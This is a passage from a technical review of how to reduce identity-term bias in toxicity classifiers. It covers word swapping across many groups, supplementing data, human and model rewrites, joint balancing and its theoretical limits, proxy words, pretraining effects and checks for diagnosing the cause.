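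When the correct label can change with the group, people need to label each group-swapped copy under the written definition, since only some copies will keep their original label. The test set also needs asymmetric pairs, whose two sentences have different correct labels, with a human label for each sentence. Templates that give every group the same label cannot show whether the classifier still distinguishes between groups when the correct label depends on it.

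## Extending the methods from two genders to many groups

Park and colleagues tested swapping only on gender, but wrote that their methods "can easily be extended to other identity problems", such as race. Zhang and colleagues called data augmentation "impractical to perform when there are many demographic groups". Neither group tested its claim. Park and colleagues are right that the program needs only a new word list, but whether its output is useful depends on how many copies it makes and how many of them still make sense.

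### How fast the copies multiply

If the list has k terms, a comment that mentions one of them has k − 1 possible copies, which is 1 for two genders and 49 for 50 terms. With 50 terms, the 868 Wikipedia comments containing "gay" produce 42,532 copies. A comment with m mentions has kᵐ − 1 possible copies if the program replaces each mention independently. For 50 terms, that is 2,499 copies for two mentions and 124,999 for three. A comment that compares Muslims with Christians has two mentions, and 50 of its 2,500 versions, counting the original, compare a group with itself.

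A computer can easily train on 42,532 short texts, but checking them is harder. Fifty terms form 1,225 pairs, and someone has to decide for each pair whether one word can replace the other. The lexicon in *TIDE* (Klu and Sethi, 2023) has 15,123 identity terms, including plurals and other variants. Its 1,419 base entries alone form about a million pairs, too many to check by hand. A short list has its own limit, since Garg and colleagues found that the benefits barely carried over to terms left off the list.

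Swapping terms only within a kind of group, such as religion, greatly reduces the number of pairs to check and copies to make. If the 50 terms fell into five kinds of ten, there would be 225 pairs and nine copies per comment. But this evens out the labels only within each kind. Comments containing "gay" or "homosexual" are 53% toxic overall, so swapping one term for the other would leave both at 53%. To lower that rate, the list also needs words such as "straight", and the data needs enough harmless comments that contain them.

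Even swapping every term for every other only brings each term's toxic share to the average of the pool. The five terms that Zhang and colleagues counted occur in 2,566 comments, if no comment contains more than one of them, and 30.3% of those comments are toxic. Complete swapping would lower the toxic share for "gay" from 57.4% to 30.3%, but raise the share for "black" from 13.1% to 30.3%. The starting shares for two genders are usually closer together, whereas among many groups the most abused one can raise the toxic share for the rest.

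### Making fewer copies

Most published procedures avoid the growth by sampling. The algorithm in *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models* (2023) lets the user choose how many of the possible replacements to draw for each text. The swap function from Pérez-Peralta and colleagues takes a dictionary that gives each word one counterpart, so covering all the replacements for 50 terms would require 49 dictionaries.

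Details of the sampling rule matter more than they seem to. The table applies several rules to the five terms above, ignoring for the moment that "blind" and "Mexican" make poor substitutes for each other:

| Rule | Toxic share, "gay" | Toxic share, "black" | Texts in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| no copies | 57.4% | 13.1% | 2,566 |
| all four replacements, original kept | 30.3% | 30.3% | 12,830 |
| one random replacement, original kept | 44.0% | 20.5% | 5,132 |
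| one random replacement, original dropped | 16.5% | 43.7% | 2,566 |
| random draw from all five terms, original dropped | 30.3% | 30.3% | 2,566 |

Keeping the original comment and adding one copy with a different group term removes only part of the gap. Replacing the original with a copy that always uses a different term reverses the gap, because "black" then appears only in comments that were originally about another group. Drawing at random from all five terms, including the original, balances the shares without adding any texts. This extends the coin toss of Hall Maudslay and colleagues from two options to five.

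The last rule leaves few texts per term when there are many terms. With five terms, each ends up in about 513 texts, and its toxic share typically lands within about two points of 30.3%. If 50 terms shared the same 2,566 comments, each would get about 51 texts, and its toxic share would typically be off by more than six points. Each combination of original and replacement would occur about once. Hardly any sentence would then appear in versions for more than one or two groups, so the classifier would get little of the comparison across groups that swapping is supposed to supply.

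The random copies that Garg and colleagues added had little effect. Klu and Sethi had better results with more copies, adding five per identity label to the training data of a toxicity classifier and choosing the replacements least similar to the original. On template sentences, this classifier had the highest AUC and the most equal results across groups, ahead of versions supplemented with harmless Wikipedia text.

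They also tried logit pairing with software that allowed only one altered copy per comment. Here, deleting the identity term worked slightly better than replacing it, which they attribute to deletion having only one possible result. But the effects were tiny, and neither version made the classifier's predictions more stable overall than the original model's.

*RedditBias* (2021) uses a one-way swap that makes only one copy of a sentence. It replaces a minority group's term with the corresponding majority term, so "that Muslim is dangerous" becomes "that Christian is dangerous". This is meant to weaken stereotypes in a conversational model. It would be the wrong rule for a toxicity classifier because none of the copies contains "Muslim", so the share of texts containing "Muslim" that are labeled toxic would not change.

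*Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025) keeps the original mention and inserts a harmless sentence before or after the comment. Each inserted sentence names all the groups of one kind, such as every religion on the list, so one copy of the comment covers them all. ChatGPT wrote 20 sentences for each of four kinds of group (gender, sexuality, religion and race). Asymmetric pairs are rare because a toxic comment stays toxic when a harmless sentence is added.

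The paper uses these copies to adapt a model while it is in use, but they could also rebalance training data. Suppose a team made one copy of every Wikipedia comment and a quarter of the inserted sentences contained "gay". The share of comments containing the word that are labeled toxic would fall from 57.4% to 11.4%. However, the new mentions would all appear in the same 20 sentences, so a classifier could learn to ignore "gay" in those sentences and still treat it as a sign of toxicity elsewhere. To reduce this risk, a team would want hundreds of sentences, including some in which the group appears alone.

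### Counting cells for supplementation

As terms are added, the work of supplementation grows more slowly than that of augmentation because it doesn't involve comparing terms with each other. With 50 terms, two labels and five length bands, there are 500 combinations to count, and each new term adds ten.

Many of the cells are nearly empty. "Mexican" occurs in about 25 toxic comments in the Wikipedia collection, or five per length band if they are spread evenly. "Lesbian" occurs in about 15, or three per band. A count of five is typically off by two or so by chance, so the toxic share in such a cell is too unreliable to be of much use. For rare terms, this is another reason to use wide length bands and to add toxic and harmless texts together.

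Writing the missing examples by hand takes more work with each added group. *ToxSyn-PT* began with 80 handwritten sentences per group and deliberately covered few groups so that it could cover each in depth. At that rate, 50 groups would need 4,000 handwritten sentences before any machine generation started.

### Words without counterparts and words with other meanings

Swapping words among many groups requires a table with a column for each group and a word in every cell. For gender, most rows are easy to fill. For religion, *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (2021) swaps words such as "church" and "mosque", and one could add "synagogue" and "temple". But the row for "baptism" has no obvious Buddhist entry, and "temple" fits several religions.

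Longer word lists are now available. *MAFIA* (2024) has 156 word pairs for race and 86 for religion, compared with seven and six in an earlier study. The gaps remain, because languages have more words for some groups than for others. Görge and colleagues had a language model propose words for five religions and checked them by hand, which left 75 words for Islam and only 18 for Buddhism.

Other counterparts exist, but hardly anyone uses them. "Sighted" is the opposite of "blind", yet people rarely describe someone as sighted unless blindness is the subject. A copy containing "sighted" is therefore easy to recognise as a copy, which makes swapping less effective.

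"Black" and "white" cause a different problem because they also name ordinary colours. Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022) point out in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* that a word-swapping program can turn a white shirt into an Asian shirt, or exchange the colours of the pieces in a description of a chess game. Some earlier tools left both words out to prevent these errors, but this also excludes black people from the augmentation.

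Klu and Sethi marked which terms in their lexicon also have meanings unrelated to identity and tried to filter out those uses automatically. The filters also removed genuine mentions, and overall accuracy fell. Matching whole words did almost as well (an F1 of 91.1) as a model they had trained for the same task (91.9), so simple matching is good enough for counting labels. False matches matter more in swapping, because each one produces a wrong sentence. A person can settle the doubtful cases, and highlighting possible identity terms cut annotators' time per judgement from 82.5 to 45.5 seconds.

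Other words in the sentence may also be associated with the group. If a program changes only the noun in "Christians go to church", the copy reads "Muslims go to church". More seriously, if toxic comments about Muslims often mention mosques and the program never moves "mosque" into other comments, "mosque" still predicts the label after "Muslim" no longer does. Klu and Sethi list "temple", "same-sex marriage" and "kinky hair" as examples of terms their lexicon does not yet cover.

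Names are a poor guide to group membership outside gender. Qian and colleagues give the example of asking workers to rewrite a text so that "Malcolm" becomes African-American. Some would change the name, and others would leave it because Malcolm may well be black already. Görge and colleagues left names off their lists because "Markus" has Christian associations but is weak evidence of what a particular Markus believes.

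### People who belong to several groups

Swapping assumes that a person moves out of one group and into another, which fails for the many groups that overlap. In one rewriting task that Qian and colleagues examined, a worker had marked "Australian" as a word for race. Replacing it with "Black" would imply that nobody is both. "Grandmother" indicates both gender and age, so changing one while keeping the other requires care.

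Balancing each group separately can also hide a link between the label and a combination of groups. Suppose 1,000 comments mention black people and 10% are toxic, about the Wikipedia average. If 100 of them are about black women and 40% of those are toxic, then only about 6.7% of the other 900 are toxic. The toxic share for "black" would still look normal, and the share for "woman" could too.

A table that counts every pair of 50 terms by label and length has 12,250 cells, most of which will be empty. Qian and colleagues left combinations of groups for later work because their source texts rarely state several characteristics of the same person. They were also wary of inserting the missing characteristics, since writers usually mention a characteristic for a reason. Görge and colleagues likewise treat one characteristic at a time.

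Researchers often exclude comments that mention more than one group. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) builds its sets for race, gender and religion from comments that contain only one group's vocabulary. This gives clean comparisons between groups, but a moderator can't use the results to learn how the classifier treats a comment about Muslim women. A practical compromise is to count the few combinations that are common in the data or that users complain about, and to supplement those.

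### What 98,583 human rewrites achieved

PANDA, a dataset built by Qian and colleagues, is the largest attempt to solve the language problems with human labour. Over five months, 524 crowd workers produced 98,583 pairs of original and rewritten text. One worker marked the words that revealed a person's gender, race or age, another recorded which group each word indicated, and a third rewrote the text for a new group with as few changes as possible. The sources included Wikipedia, books and film reviews.

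Gender accounts for 70.0% of the rewrites, race or ethnicity for 14.7% and age for 14.6%, mainly because English pronouns show gender but not race, ethnicity or age. The imbalance is greater when the examples are divided by direction of rewriting, meaning from one category to another. The three gender categories allow six directions, with about 11,500 examples each if spread evenly, while the six racial categories allow 30 directions, with about 480 each.

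Qian and colleagues then trained BART, a language model, to do the rewriting. They used BLEU to measure, on a scale from 0 to 100, how closely the word sequences in its output matched those in human rewrites. The model scored 86.7, while two rule-based tools scored 80.6 and 72.3. All three scores are high because most words in a rewrite stay the same. The model also had the advantage of training on rewrites by the same workers. It handled pronouns better than the rule-based tools, but it still turned "A 'black Austin Powers?'" into "A 'Asian Austin Powers?'".

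To see whether this made classifiers fairer, they rewrote the training data for several standard language tasks, keeping the labels and the number of texts the same. They then measured how often a classifier's prediction changed when the rewriting model altered a test sentence. On average, this rate fell from 4.31% to 3.47%, while the average task score fell by about 0.7 points. Most of the improvement was on the task of judging whether two questions are duplicates, where the rate fell from 6.4% to 3.2%. On the smallest task, deciding whether one text implies another, the rate rose from 5.0% to 6.6%.

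This is weak evidence for groups other than men and women. Race was the attribute changed in only 2% to 28% of the altered test sentences, depending on the task. The same model also rewrote the training and test sentences, so the classifiers may partly have learned to handle patterns specific to its rewrites.

A separate experiment does give results by characteristic. Qian and colleagues trained the language model RoBERTa from scratch on rewritten text and checked how often it treated template sentences about two groups significantly differently. The table gives the percentage of such pairs with ordinary and with rewritten training text:

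| Training text | Gender | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 gigabytes | 36.1 → 19.9 | 27.3 → 23.8 | 42.9 → 38.9 |
| 160 gigabytes | 40.6 → 35.7 | 28.4 → 27.6 | 36.4 → 41.7 |

Results improved most for gender at both training set sizes. They improved a little for race, but got worse for age with the larger training set. The method extends to other groups, as Park and colleagues expected, but with much less benefit.

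Human rewriters also made errors. Experts who audited 300 of the rewrites found incomplete or incorrect changes in 25.7% and altered facts in 44.7%, such as "Queen Victoria" changed to "King Victor". Qian and colleagues removed 43 examples that had created new racial slurs or cast historically oppressed groups as oppressors, including one in which "white supremacy" had become "Cherokee supremacy". An expert who checked the labels of 125 rewritten texts agreed with the original label for 116.

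None of the tasks was toxicity detection. Qian and colleagues advise caution with that task, because under some definitions an attack is hate speech only if it targets a minority.

### Letting a language model choose the word

In December 2025, Görge and colleagues tested whether a current language model could make swapping work for age and religion. Their program first skips any sentence that contains a year or a word such as "election", "war" or "killed", to avoid falsifying history. For the rest, the model chooses the replacement word 80% of the time, and the program otherwise picks one at random for variety. A language model then rejects copies that are ungrammatical or false.

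This method was compared with plain swapping on 50 million words and word fragments of news, web text and Wikipedia. These texts have no labels, so imbalance here means how far the groups' shares of all mentions are from equal. One person judged 100 sentences for each method and counted a decision as correct if the copy was sound or if the program had rightly left the sentence alone.

| Characteristic | Method | Sentences changed | Fall in imbalance | Correct decisions |
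|---|---|---|---|---|
| gender | plain swapping | 38% | 44% | 40% |
| gender | language model | 16% | 63% | 77% |
| age | plain swapping | 34% | 85% | 23% |
| age | language model | 2% | 6% | 78% |
| religion | plain swapping | 30% | 47% | 6% |
| religion | language model | 6% | 7% | 46% |

For gender, the language model improved both balance and quality. For age and religion, it gained quality by hardly changing anything. It altered only 2% of the sentences, so much of the 78% correctness for age probably comes from sentences it correctly left unchanged. Görge and colleagues write that correctness exceeded 70%, but their table gives 46% for religion.

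They explain the difference by how people use these words. Writers have to call an engineer "he" or "she" even if gender is irrelevant, but they mention religion or age mostly when it matters to the story. One news sentence concerned a teacher who, according to her supporters, lost her job at a Catholic school after an obituary named her female partner. Plain swapping changed the school to a "muni school", and the language model changed it to a Hindu school. The language model's version is fluent, but it loses the link to the Church's position on same-sex relationships, which was presumably the point of the report.

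Some of the errors may come from the instructions, which give "The Jewish monk meditated daily" as a good replacement for a sentence about a Buddhist monk, and "Buddhist gathered for worship" as natural English. Better examples and a stronger model would probably raise the 46%, but they would not make religion incidental to sentences that are about it. The opening filter would also be an obstacle in toxicity data, because it skips politics and killing, which are common subjects in online abuse.

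Görge and colleagues trained models only on the data they had altered for gender, so the effect of the religion and age versions on model bias remains untested. The closest evidence is the Dutch experiment by Bauer and colleagues, which also swapped nationalities and religions and had mixed results.

### What cheap generation has changed

Writing new texts avoids the need for counterparts, and language models have made it cheap. *PersonaHate* aimed for 1,000 hateful and 1,000 harmless texts for each of 34 groups, and produced all but 548 of the 68,000. Its largest group has only 1.17 times as many texts as its smallest, compared with 894 times in HateXplain, whose posts people wrote. Adding a group takes 4,570 more requests to each model and costs about $3.50 in generation fees, assuming the experiment's $120 is split evenly among the groups.

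The empty cells that made covering many groups seem impractical in 2020 are therefore no longer a serious obstacle, at least for one group at a time. However, every request asked for two or three sentences, and the median text from GPT-4o-mini was over 400 characters long, so a team using such data would still lack short comments like "I am a gay man" unless it asked for them.

Generated text has also made it easier to test classifiers on groups that older datasets neglect, because it can supply enough examples of each group to reveal gaps in performance. On machine-written texts about the same 34 groups, the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 caught 85% of the hate speech about religion but only 73% of that about sexuality. Its F1 ranged from 63.5 for straight people to 92.8 for Christians.

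Covering combinations of groups is also affordable. The 34 groups form 561 pairs, which would cost about $2,000 to cover at the same rate, and some pairs make no sense. It is harder to check whether the generated texts resemble what people write. A team can compare them with real texts for a common group, but may have none for a rare combination. A classifier that does well on invented abuse of disabled Muslims could therefore still miss real abuse of them. This risk is worth taking seriously because synthetic data has brought modest gains on human-written posts.

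### Groups marked by dialect

Both methods start by finding a word that names a group, so neither works when a group can be identified only by how its members write. In African-American English, "he be working" means that he works regularly, but no word in the sentence names the group. Swapping the group would require translating the whole sentence. Changing it to "he is working" loses the habitual meaning, and changing every "is" to "be" in standard English text would produce a caricature of the dialect.

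Swapping can also copy labeling errors. If annotators who did not know the dialect marked a harmless comment as toxic, its translated copy would get the same wrong label, and the classifier would learn to be equally wrong about both versions.

Supplementation is the better starting point, using comments written by people who use the dialect rather than comments that contain a particular term. Speakers of the dialect should label these comments, and should also relabel a sample of the existing ones before anyone calculates how many to add. A language model could easily produce more examples, but only speakers can judge whether the text sounds like something they would say.

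## Why a balanced training set can still produce a biased classifier

A classifier may still be biased even if the team's additions are realistic, its copies have the right labels, and 9.6% of the training comments containing "gay" are toxic, the same share as in the rest of the training set. The team has balanced single words, but a classifier works from whole comments. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) separates the goal of a dataset in which no single word helps to predict the label from the goal of a classifier whose predictions stay the same when an irrelevant feature of the text changes.

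### Pairs of words that still predict the label

*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) illustrates the difference with a training set of four phrases. The right half of the table shows a parallel case with an identity term.

| Sentiment | Label | Toxicity | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "very good" | positive | "he's so gay" | toxic |
| "very bad" | negative | "he's so smart" | harmless |
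| "not good" | negative | "he's not gay" | harmless |
| "not bad" | positive | "he's not smart" | toxic |

In both halves, every word appears equally often with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A classifier can still get all the training phrases right by memorising word pairs. It will then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good", and it has no basis for classifying "good" on its own. The toxicity classifier will likewise flag "I'm so gay and my mum has always known".

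The same thing can happen in a large collection. Suppose 1,000 comments contain "gay" and 96 of them are toxic. If 100 of the 1,000 also contain "you" and 60 of those are toxic, the toxic share is 60% for comments with both words and 4% for the other 900. "You" occurs in so many other comments that its own toxic share can still be average. A classifier trained on this data may learn to flag "Are you gay too? Our group meets on Fridays."

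Balancing pairs as well is the obvious repair, but extending this to ever larger combinations eventually removes the information a classifier needs. Schwartz and Stanovsky use a function of two inputs that returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The answer depends entirely on the two inputs together and can't be predicted from either alone. Balancing the pairs would require adding each one again with the opposite answer, which would leave nothing to learn. Similarly, if the longest document in a text dataset has n words, balancing every combination of up to n words makes each complete text equally likely to have any label.

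Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether an intermediate degree of balancing could remove the misleading links and keep the useful ones. They also doubt that removing every link is desirable, because readers rely on default assumptions, such as that people are happy to receive a gift. They make an exception for social biases, where the purpose is to prevent the default assumption. They concede that balancing removes some misleading links and can improve results on new data.

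The extreme case poses little risk to a team that balances 50 identity terms, because swear words and threats remain as informative as before. In practice, it helps to check the label shares for a few common pairs, such as each term with "you", "I" or "so", and to spread the added examples across those pairs.

### What joint balancing changes

Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, study the general operation behind these remedies, which they call joint balancing. If P is the original distribution of texts X, labels Y and groups Z, the balanced distribution Q is

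Q(X, Y, Z) = P(X, Y, Z) × P(Y) P(Z) / P(Y, Z)

The last factor, P(Y) / P(Y | Z), is a weight for each combination of label and group. For comments containing "gay", it is 0.096 / 0.574 ≈ 0.17 if the comment is toxic and 0.904 / 0.426 ≈ 2.12 if it is harmless. The 498 toxic comments then count as 83 and the 370 harmless ones as 785, so 9.6% of the weighted total is toxic. Dropping, repeating or resampling comments can have the same effect. Supplementation reaches the same label share but increases the number of comments that mention the group.

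Balancing only the labels does not balance the number of texts that mention a group against the number that don't, and it can make the two less even. Suppose a quarter of all texts are toxic, and every toxic text and a third of the harmless ones mention the group. Half of all texts then mention the group. Giving the toxic and harmless classes equal total weight raises that share to two thirds.

The weight depends only on the label and the group, so every toxic comment containing "gay" gets the same weight, 0.17, regardless of the rest of its text. Joint balancing therefore changes how much each combination of label and group counts, but not the mix of texts within it. If the toxic comments about one group differ in kind from those about other groups, they still differ after balancing.

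### Labels that come before the text and labels that come after

Whether such differences exist depends largely on how the data was produced. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, describe two cases with product and film reviews. In the first, a reviewer gives a film two stars and then writes a text explaining the rating, so the label shapes the text. In the second, the label is whether readers voted a review helpful, and the text shapes the label because readers vote after reading it. Researchers call the first kind of task anti-causal (label-first) and the second causal (text-first).

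Schrouff and colleagues prove that joint balancing works if the original data meet two conditions:

- Among texts with the same label, the content that ought to decide the label is unrelated to the group.
- Among texts about the same group, the wording that depends on the group gives no further information about the label or about that content.

Under these conditions, the best possible classifier on the balanced data has the same average error on new texts however strongly group and label are linked in them, and no other classifier does better on those texts. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so balancing may work without them. A real network may also perform worse than the best possible classifier.

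Label-first data usually meet the first condition, but text-first data often don't. Suppose that 10% of comments in a large collection are attacks and annotators label exactly those as toxic, except among 1,000 comments about one group, 190 of which are labeled toxic. Following the supplementation formula, the team adds 900 harmless comments about the group, which lowers the share labeled toxic from 19% to 10%. The result depends on where the 190 labels came from. In one case, 100 of the comments are attacks and the other 90 are harmless comments that annotators labeled toxic because of the group's name. In the other, all 190 are attacks, because whoever collected the data included too many attacks on the group.

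| After the additions | Annotators caused the link | Sampling caused the link | Rest of the collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments with the label "toxic" | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Comments that are attacks | 5.3% | 10% | 10% |
| Harmless comments with the label "toxic" | 5% | 0% | 0% |

Both columns have the same label shares, but only the second fully removes the bias. In the first, a harmless comment about the group still has a 5% chance of being labelled toxic, down from 10%, while other harmless comments have no chance. The 90 wrongly labelled comments probably have something in common, such as frankness about sex, and a classifier can keep flagging that kind of comment for this group alone. Balancing has also made attacks rarer among comments about the group than among other comments, a correlation that did not exist before.

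### Where balancing worked and where it failed

Schrouff and colleagues tested this on data with an artificial link between the label and an irrelevant feature. For the label-first case, they added red or blue noise to the top of handwritten digit images and trained networks to tell small digits from large ones. For the text-first case, they marked common words in Amazon reviews, so that "the" became "thexxxx" in some reviews and "theyyyy" in others, and trained BERT to predict the reviews' helpfulness votes.

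The table's second column gives accuracy on data with the same link (or lack of one) between label and feature as the training set. The last two columns use data in which label and feature are unrelated. The worst group is the combination of label and feature with the lowest accuracy.

| Training data | Accuracy, same kind of data | Accuracy, unlinked data | Worst group, unlinked data |
|---|---|---|---|
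| digits, linked | 0.937 | 0.717 | 0.380 |
| digits, jointly balanced | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.836 |
| reviews, only labels balanced | 0.658 | 0.558 | 0.092 |
| reviews, jointly balanced | 0.574 | 0.583 | 0.399 |
| digits, balanced, with a second hidden factor | 0.769 | 0.647 | 0.555 |
| digits, balanced, with entangled features | 0.903 | 0.672 | 0.000 |

Balancing nearly solved the problem for the plain digits. For the reviews, it raised worst-group accuracy from 0.092 to 0.399, a large gain, though the model still misclassified three in five reviews in that group. Accuracy fell from 0.658 to 0.574, but part of the first model's accuracy came from exploiting the link, so Schrouff and colleagues somewhat overstate the loss when they describe it as a high cost. On unlinked data, the balanced model was slightly more accurate, at 0.583 against 0.558, although neither score is far above the 0.5 expected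 from guessing.

In the fifth row, the pictures also contained a green cross on the left or right, whose position was related to both the digit and the colour. The researchers balanced the colour but not the cross, as a team would if it didn't know the cross mattered. For comments, the equivalent of the cross could be the forum or the topic of the thread.

The most serious failure is in the last row, where the colour depended on the label and the feature together, so the picture had no separate mark for the feature. Restated in terms of comments, a smaller example from the same paper has half of all comments toxic and half mentioning a group, with the two independent. The classifier's only input is whether at least one of these is true of a comment. At least one is true of three of the four equally common kinds of comment, and two of those three are toxic, so the best score the classifier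 can give them is 2/3. The fourth kind gets 0. At a cut-off of 0.5, the classifier flags every harmless comment that mentions the group and no other harmless comment, even though the data are balanced.

The word "gay" poses a mild form of this problem because it can name a group or serve as an insult. A classifier that can't distinguish the two uses can rely only on the word's combined association with the labels across both.

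### Which case toxicity labelling resembles

None of these papers classifies toxicity labelling, so the classification here is inferred from their definitions. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021) treats detecting a writer's intent as text-first if other people assign the intent after reading the text. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, applies the same rule to any label that annotators add to existing text. Crowd workers labelled the Wikipedia comments long after other people had written them. By this rule, the toxicity labels are text-first, like helpfulness votes, and joint balancing has no general guarantee of success.

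The rule isn't conclusive, because text-first data can still meet the conditions if sampling alone created the link, as in the second column of the invented example. Balancing should therefore remove much of whatever the extra sampling of blocked users added to the link for "gay". But it can't fully remove the effect of annotators who reacted to the word, or separate the word's two meanings. This is consistent with the false positive gap that remained after Dixon and colleagues balanced their data, though the gap may also have remained because they covered only the worst terms.

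Text that someone writes to fit a label, such as a template or a hateful comment requested from a language model, is label-first. A supplemented training set may contain both label-first text and text that was labeled after it was written, and a method that suits one kind may not suit the other.

### When the group's name matters to the meaning

A more basic limit concerns words that a good classifier has to use. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes two properties of a word. Its probability of necessity is the chance that the correct label would change if another suitable word replaced it. Its probability of sufficiency for a label is the chance that adding it to a text with a different label would change the correct label to that one. Both are low for a director's name in a film review. "Not" has a high probability of necessity, because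 removing it often reverses the meaning, but a low probability of sufficiency.

By these definitions, "gay" is irrelevant to the label in "I am a gay man" and necessary in "That's so gay".

Joshi and colleagues tested both kinds of feature on a task where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The irrelevant feature was a pair of exclamation marks they added to some sentences, and the necessary one was word overlap between the two sentences. They balanced the labels, trained RoBERTa only on examples with a feature or only on those without it, and tested it on both groups. Performance was about the same across groups for the exclamation marks. For word overlap, a model trained on high-overlap pairs did badly on low-overlap pairs, although overlap did not predict the label in its training data.

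One explanation is that a necessary word works together with other words, and the classifier has to learn each combination. When the task is to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, recognising that two similar sentences do requires knowledge of synonyms, while judging two dissimilar ones may require knowledge of geography. Attacks on Muslims and attacks on women rely on different stereotypes, so a classifier that has learned to recognise one may miss the other, even if the same share of examples is toxic for both groups. Balancing still helps because it gives rare combinations more weight, but adding more examples of them is a better remedy.

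Researchers often test for bias by checking whether a simple program can recover the group from a classifier's internal numbers. After balancing, such a program could still detect word overlap with 91.5% accuracy, compared with 90.5% before. But a classifier must keep some record of the word to distinguish "That's so gay" from "That's so straight", so finding that record does not prove bias.

### Words that travel with the group

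Balancing an identity term does not change the other words that reveal the group. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) trained RoBERTa to predict people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed. Proxy words such as "mother" remained, and they let the model treat men and women differently. It correctly classified surgeons more often if their biographies had originally used "he".

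Steed and colleagues dropped biographies with the more common pronoun until each occupation had as many women as men. The gaps in accuracy hardly changed, and across occupations they correlated at 0.94 with the gaps before balancing. They point out that resampling changes how often words occur together but not the sentences in which people use them. If biographies of female surgeons tend to mention different things from those of male surgeons, having equal numbers of both doesn't change that.

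Gender swapping has an advantage over supplementation in controlling proxy words, which indicate a group without naming it. The swapped copy of a woman's biography describes the same career as the original, whereas each supplementary comment brings its own vocabulary. To look for proxy words, a team can remove the identity terms from the comments, train a simple word-counting classifier to predict the group, and count the labels of comments containing the words with the largest weights.

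### Links that come from pretraining

To find out how much of the bias comes from pretraining, Steed and colleagues removed comments that mention any of 50 identity terms from the Wikipedia training set, either only the toxic ones or all of them. The pretrained model's bias across terms correlated with its original bias at 0.99 when only the toxic comments were removed and at 0.93 when all were removed. In the second case, the model had no labelled example containing "gay" but still classified the word on its own as toxic.

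A version of RoBERTa without pretraining no longer showed the pattern once all the mentions were removed (the correlation was 0.09). But its average accuracy on the full data was only 67%, compared with 94% for the pretrained version, so training from scratch is not a practical remedy. The correlations describe only which terms fare worst, not how high the false positive rates are, and those rates did fall in the pretrained models as mentions became fewer.

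The same paper also contains evidence that the bias does not come from pretraining alone. Across its experiments, a 10% increase in the toxic share of a term's mentions went with a 6.3% rise in false positives, while a large increase in the pretrained model's negative associations with the term went with a rise of only 3.7%. Removing those associations before training on the task had little effect on the final gaps. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024), which used the same two tasks, likewise attributes most of the bias to the labelled data. The most likely explanation is that the task data matter most, but that they link the term to the label in many more ways than the one count a team balances.

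The choice of pretrained model still affects bias. *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (2025) trained sentiment classifiers for Bengali and tested each on several splits of the evaluation data. Some classifiers favoured the same gender, religion or nationality in every split. This happened less often with BanglaBERT, a model made for Bengali, than with the multilingual mBERT. The difference suggests that training on the task changes some models more easily than others.

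Pretraining matters more when a model gets no training on the task. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) asked four language models which of two people a pronoun refers to. They measured how much more often a model chose each occupation for "he" than for "she", with and without a prompt describing the task. The correlation between these differences with and without the prompt was at least 0.94 for every model.

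Balanced examples in the prompt weakened the bias but left its pattern largely unchanged. For Llama 3 8B, the average difference between "he" and "she" fell from 27.8 points with no examples to 18.3 with 100 examples that represented occupations equally and mixed stereotyped and non-stereotyped answers. It fell to 15.1 with 100 examples that contradicted the stereotypes and concentrated on the most biased occupations, but the remaining bias still had a correlation of 0.91 with the original pattern. Sivakumar and colleagues found weaker correlations for some other characteristics, such as nationality and sexual orientation, in a question-answering task.

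This doesn't contradict the results for RoBERTa, because training on 100,000 labelled comments changes the model's weights and putting examples in a prompt does not.

The models in Wang and Song's test worked only from prompts, so an imbalance in a team's labelled comments can't explain why they missed hate against women either. When three of the models missed a hateful statement about women, between 56% and 73% of their explanations described it as personal or denied that it targeted a group. When they correctly classified the same statement about other groups, at most 7% of their explanations did so. An explanation may not reflect how a model reached its answer, but this pattern is consistent enough to suggest that the models apply a narrower idea of hate speech to women. Balanced examples that lack this specific contrast would probably not correct the problem.

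### Telling the causes apart

The causes need different fixes, so it helps to find out which one is responsible before adding more data. The table lists checks based on the mechanisms above.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of words | keep the identity term in a template and vary the words beside it | false positives occur only beside certain words |
| Proxy words | replace identity terms in real comments with a placeholder | harmless comments about the group still score too high |
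| Annotators | have group members relabel a sample of the "toxic" comments | more of them turn out harmless than for other groups |
| Pretraining | train without any comments that contain the term, then score it in neutral sentences | the term still raises the score |
| A second factor | compare error rates within each forum, topic and length band | the gap shrinks or disappears within the bands |

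More than one check may give a positive result. For instance, a high score on the pretraining check could also come from related words that remain in the training data, so it helps to repeat that check with a different pretrained model.

Schrouff and colleagues did a similar diagnosis on a classifier that detected blond hair in photographs of celebrities. About half of the women were blond, but only 7% of the men were. Joint balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 0.314 to 0.674, still below the average accuracy of 0.839. They first tried a network pretrained on other images, in case the original had learned poor features. Worst-group accuracy rose to 0.726, but the difference in error rates between men and women barely changed.

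Next they returned to the unbalanced photographs and added a penalty for treating men and women with the same hair colour differently. If the features were entangled, they expected accuracy to settle at a reasonable level, because the penalty would push the network towards features unrelated to gender. If there was a second hidden factor, they expected accuracy to fall in the worst group. It fell to 0.146, which suggests a second factor, although none of the attributes recorded for the photographs was an obvious candidate. The error rates for men and women were almost exactly equal, so this model would have ranked best of the four if judged on that alone.

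### Adding a fairness penalty to balanced data

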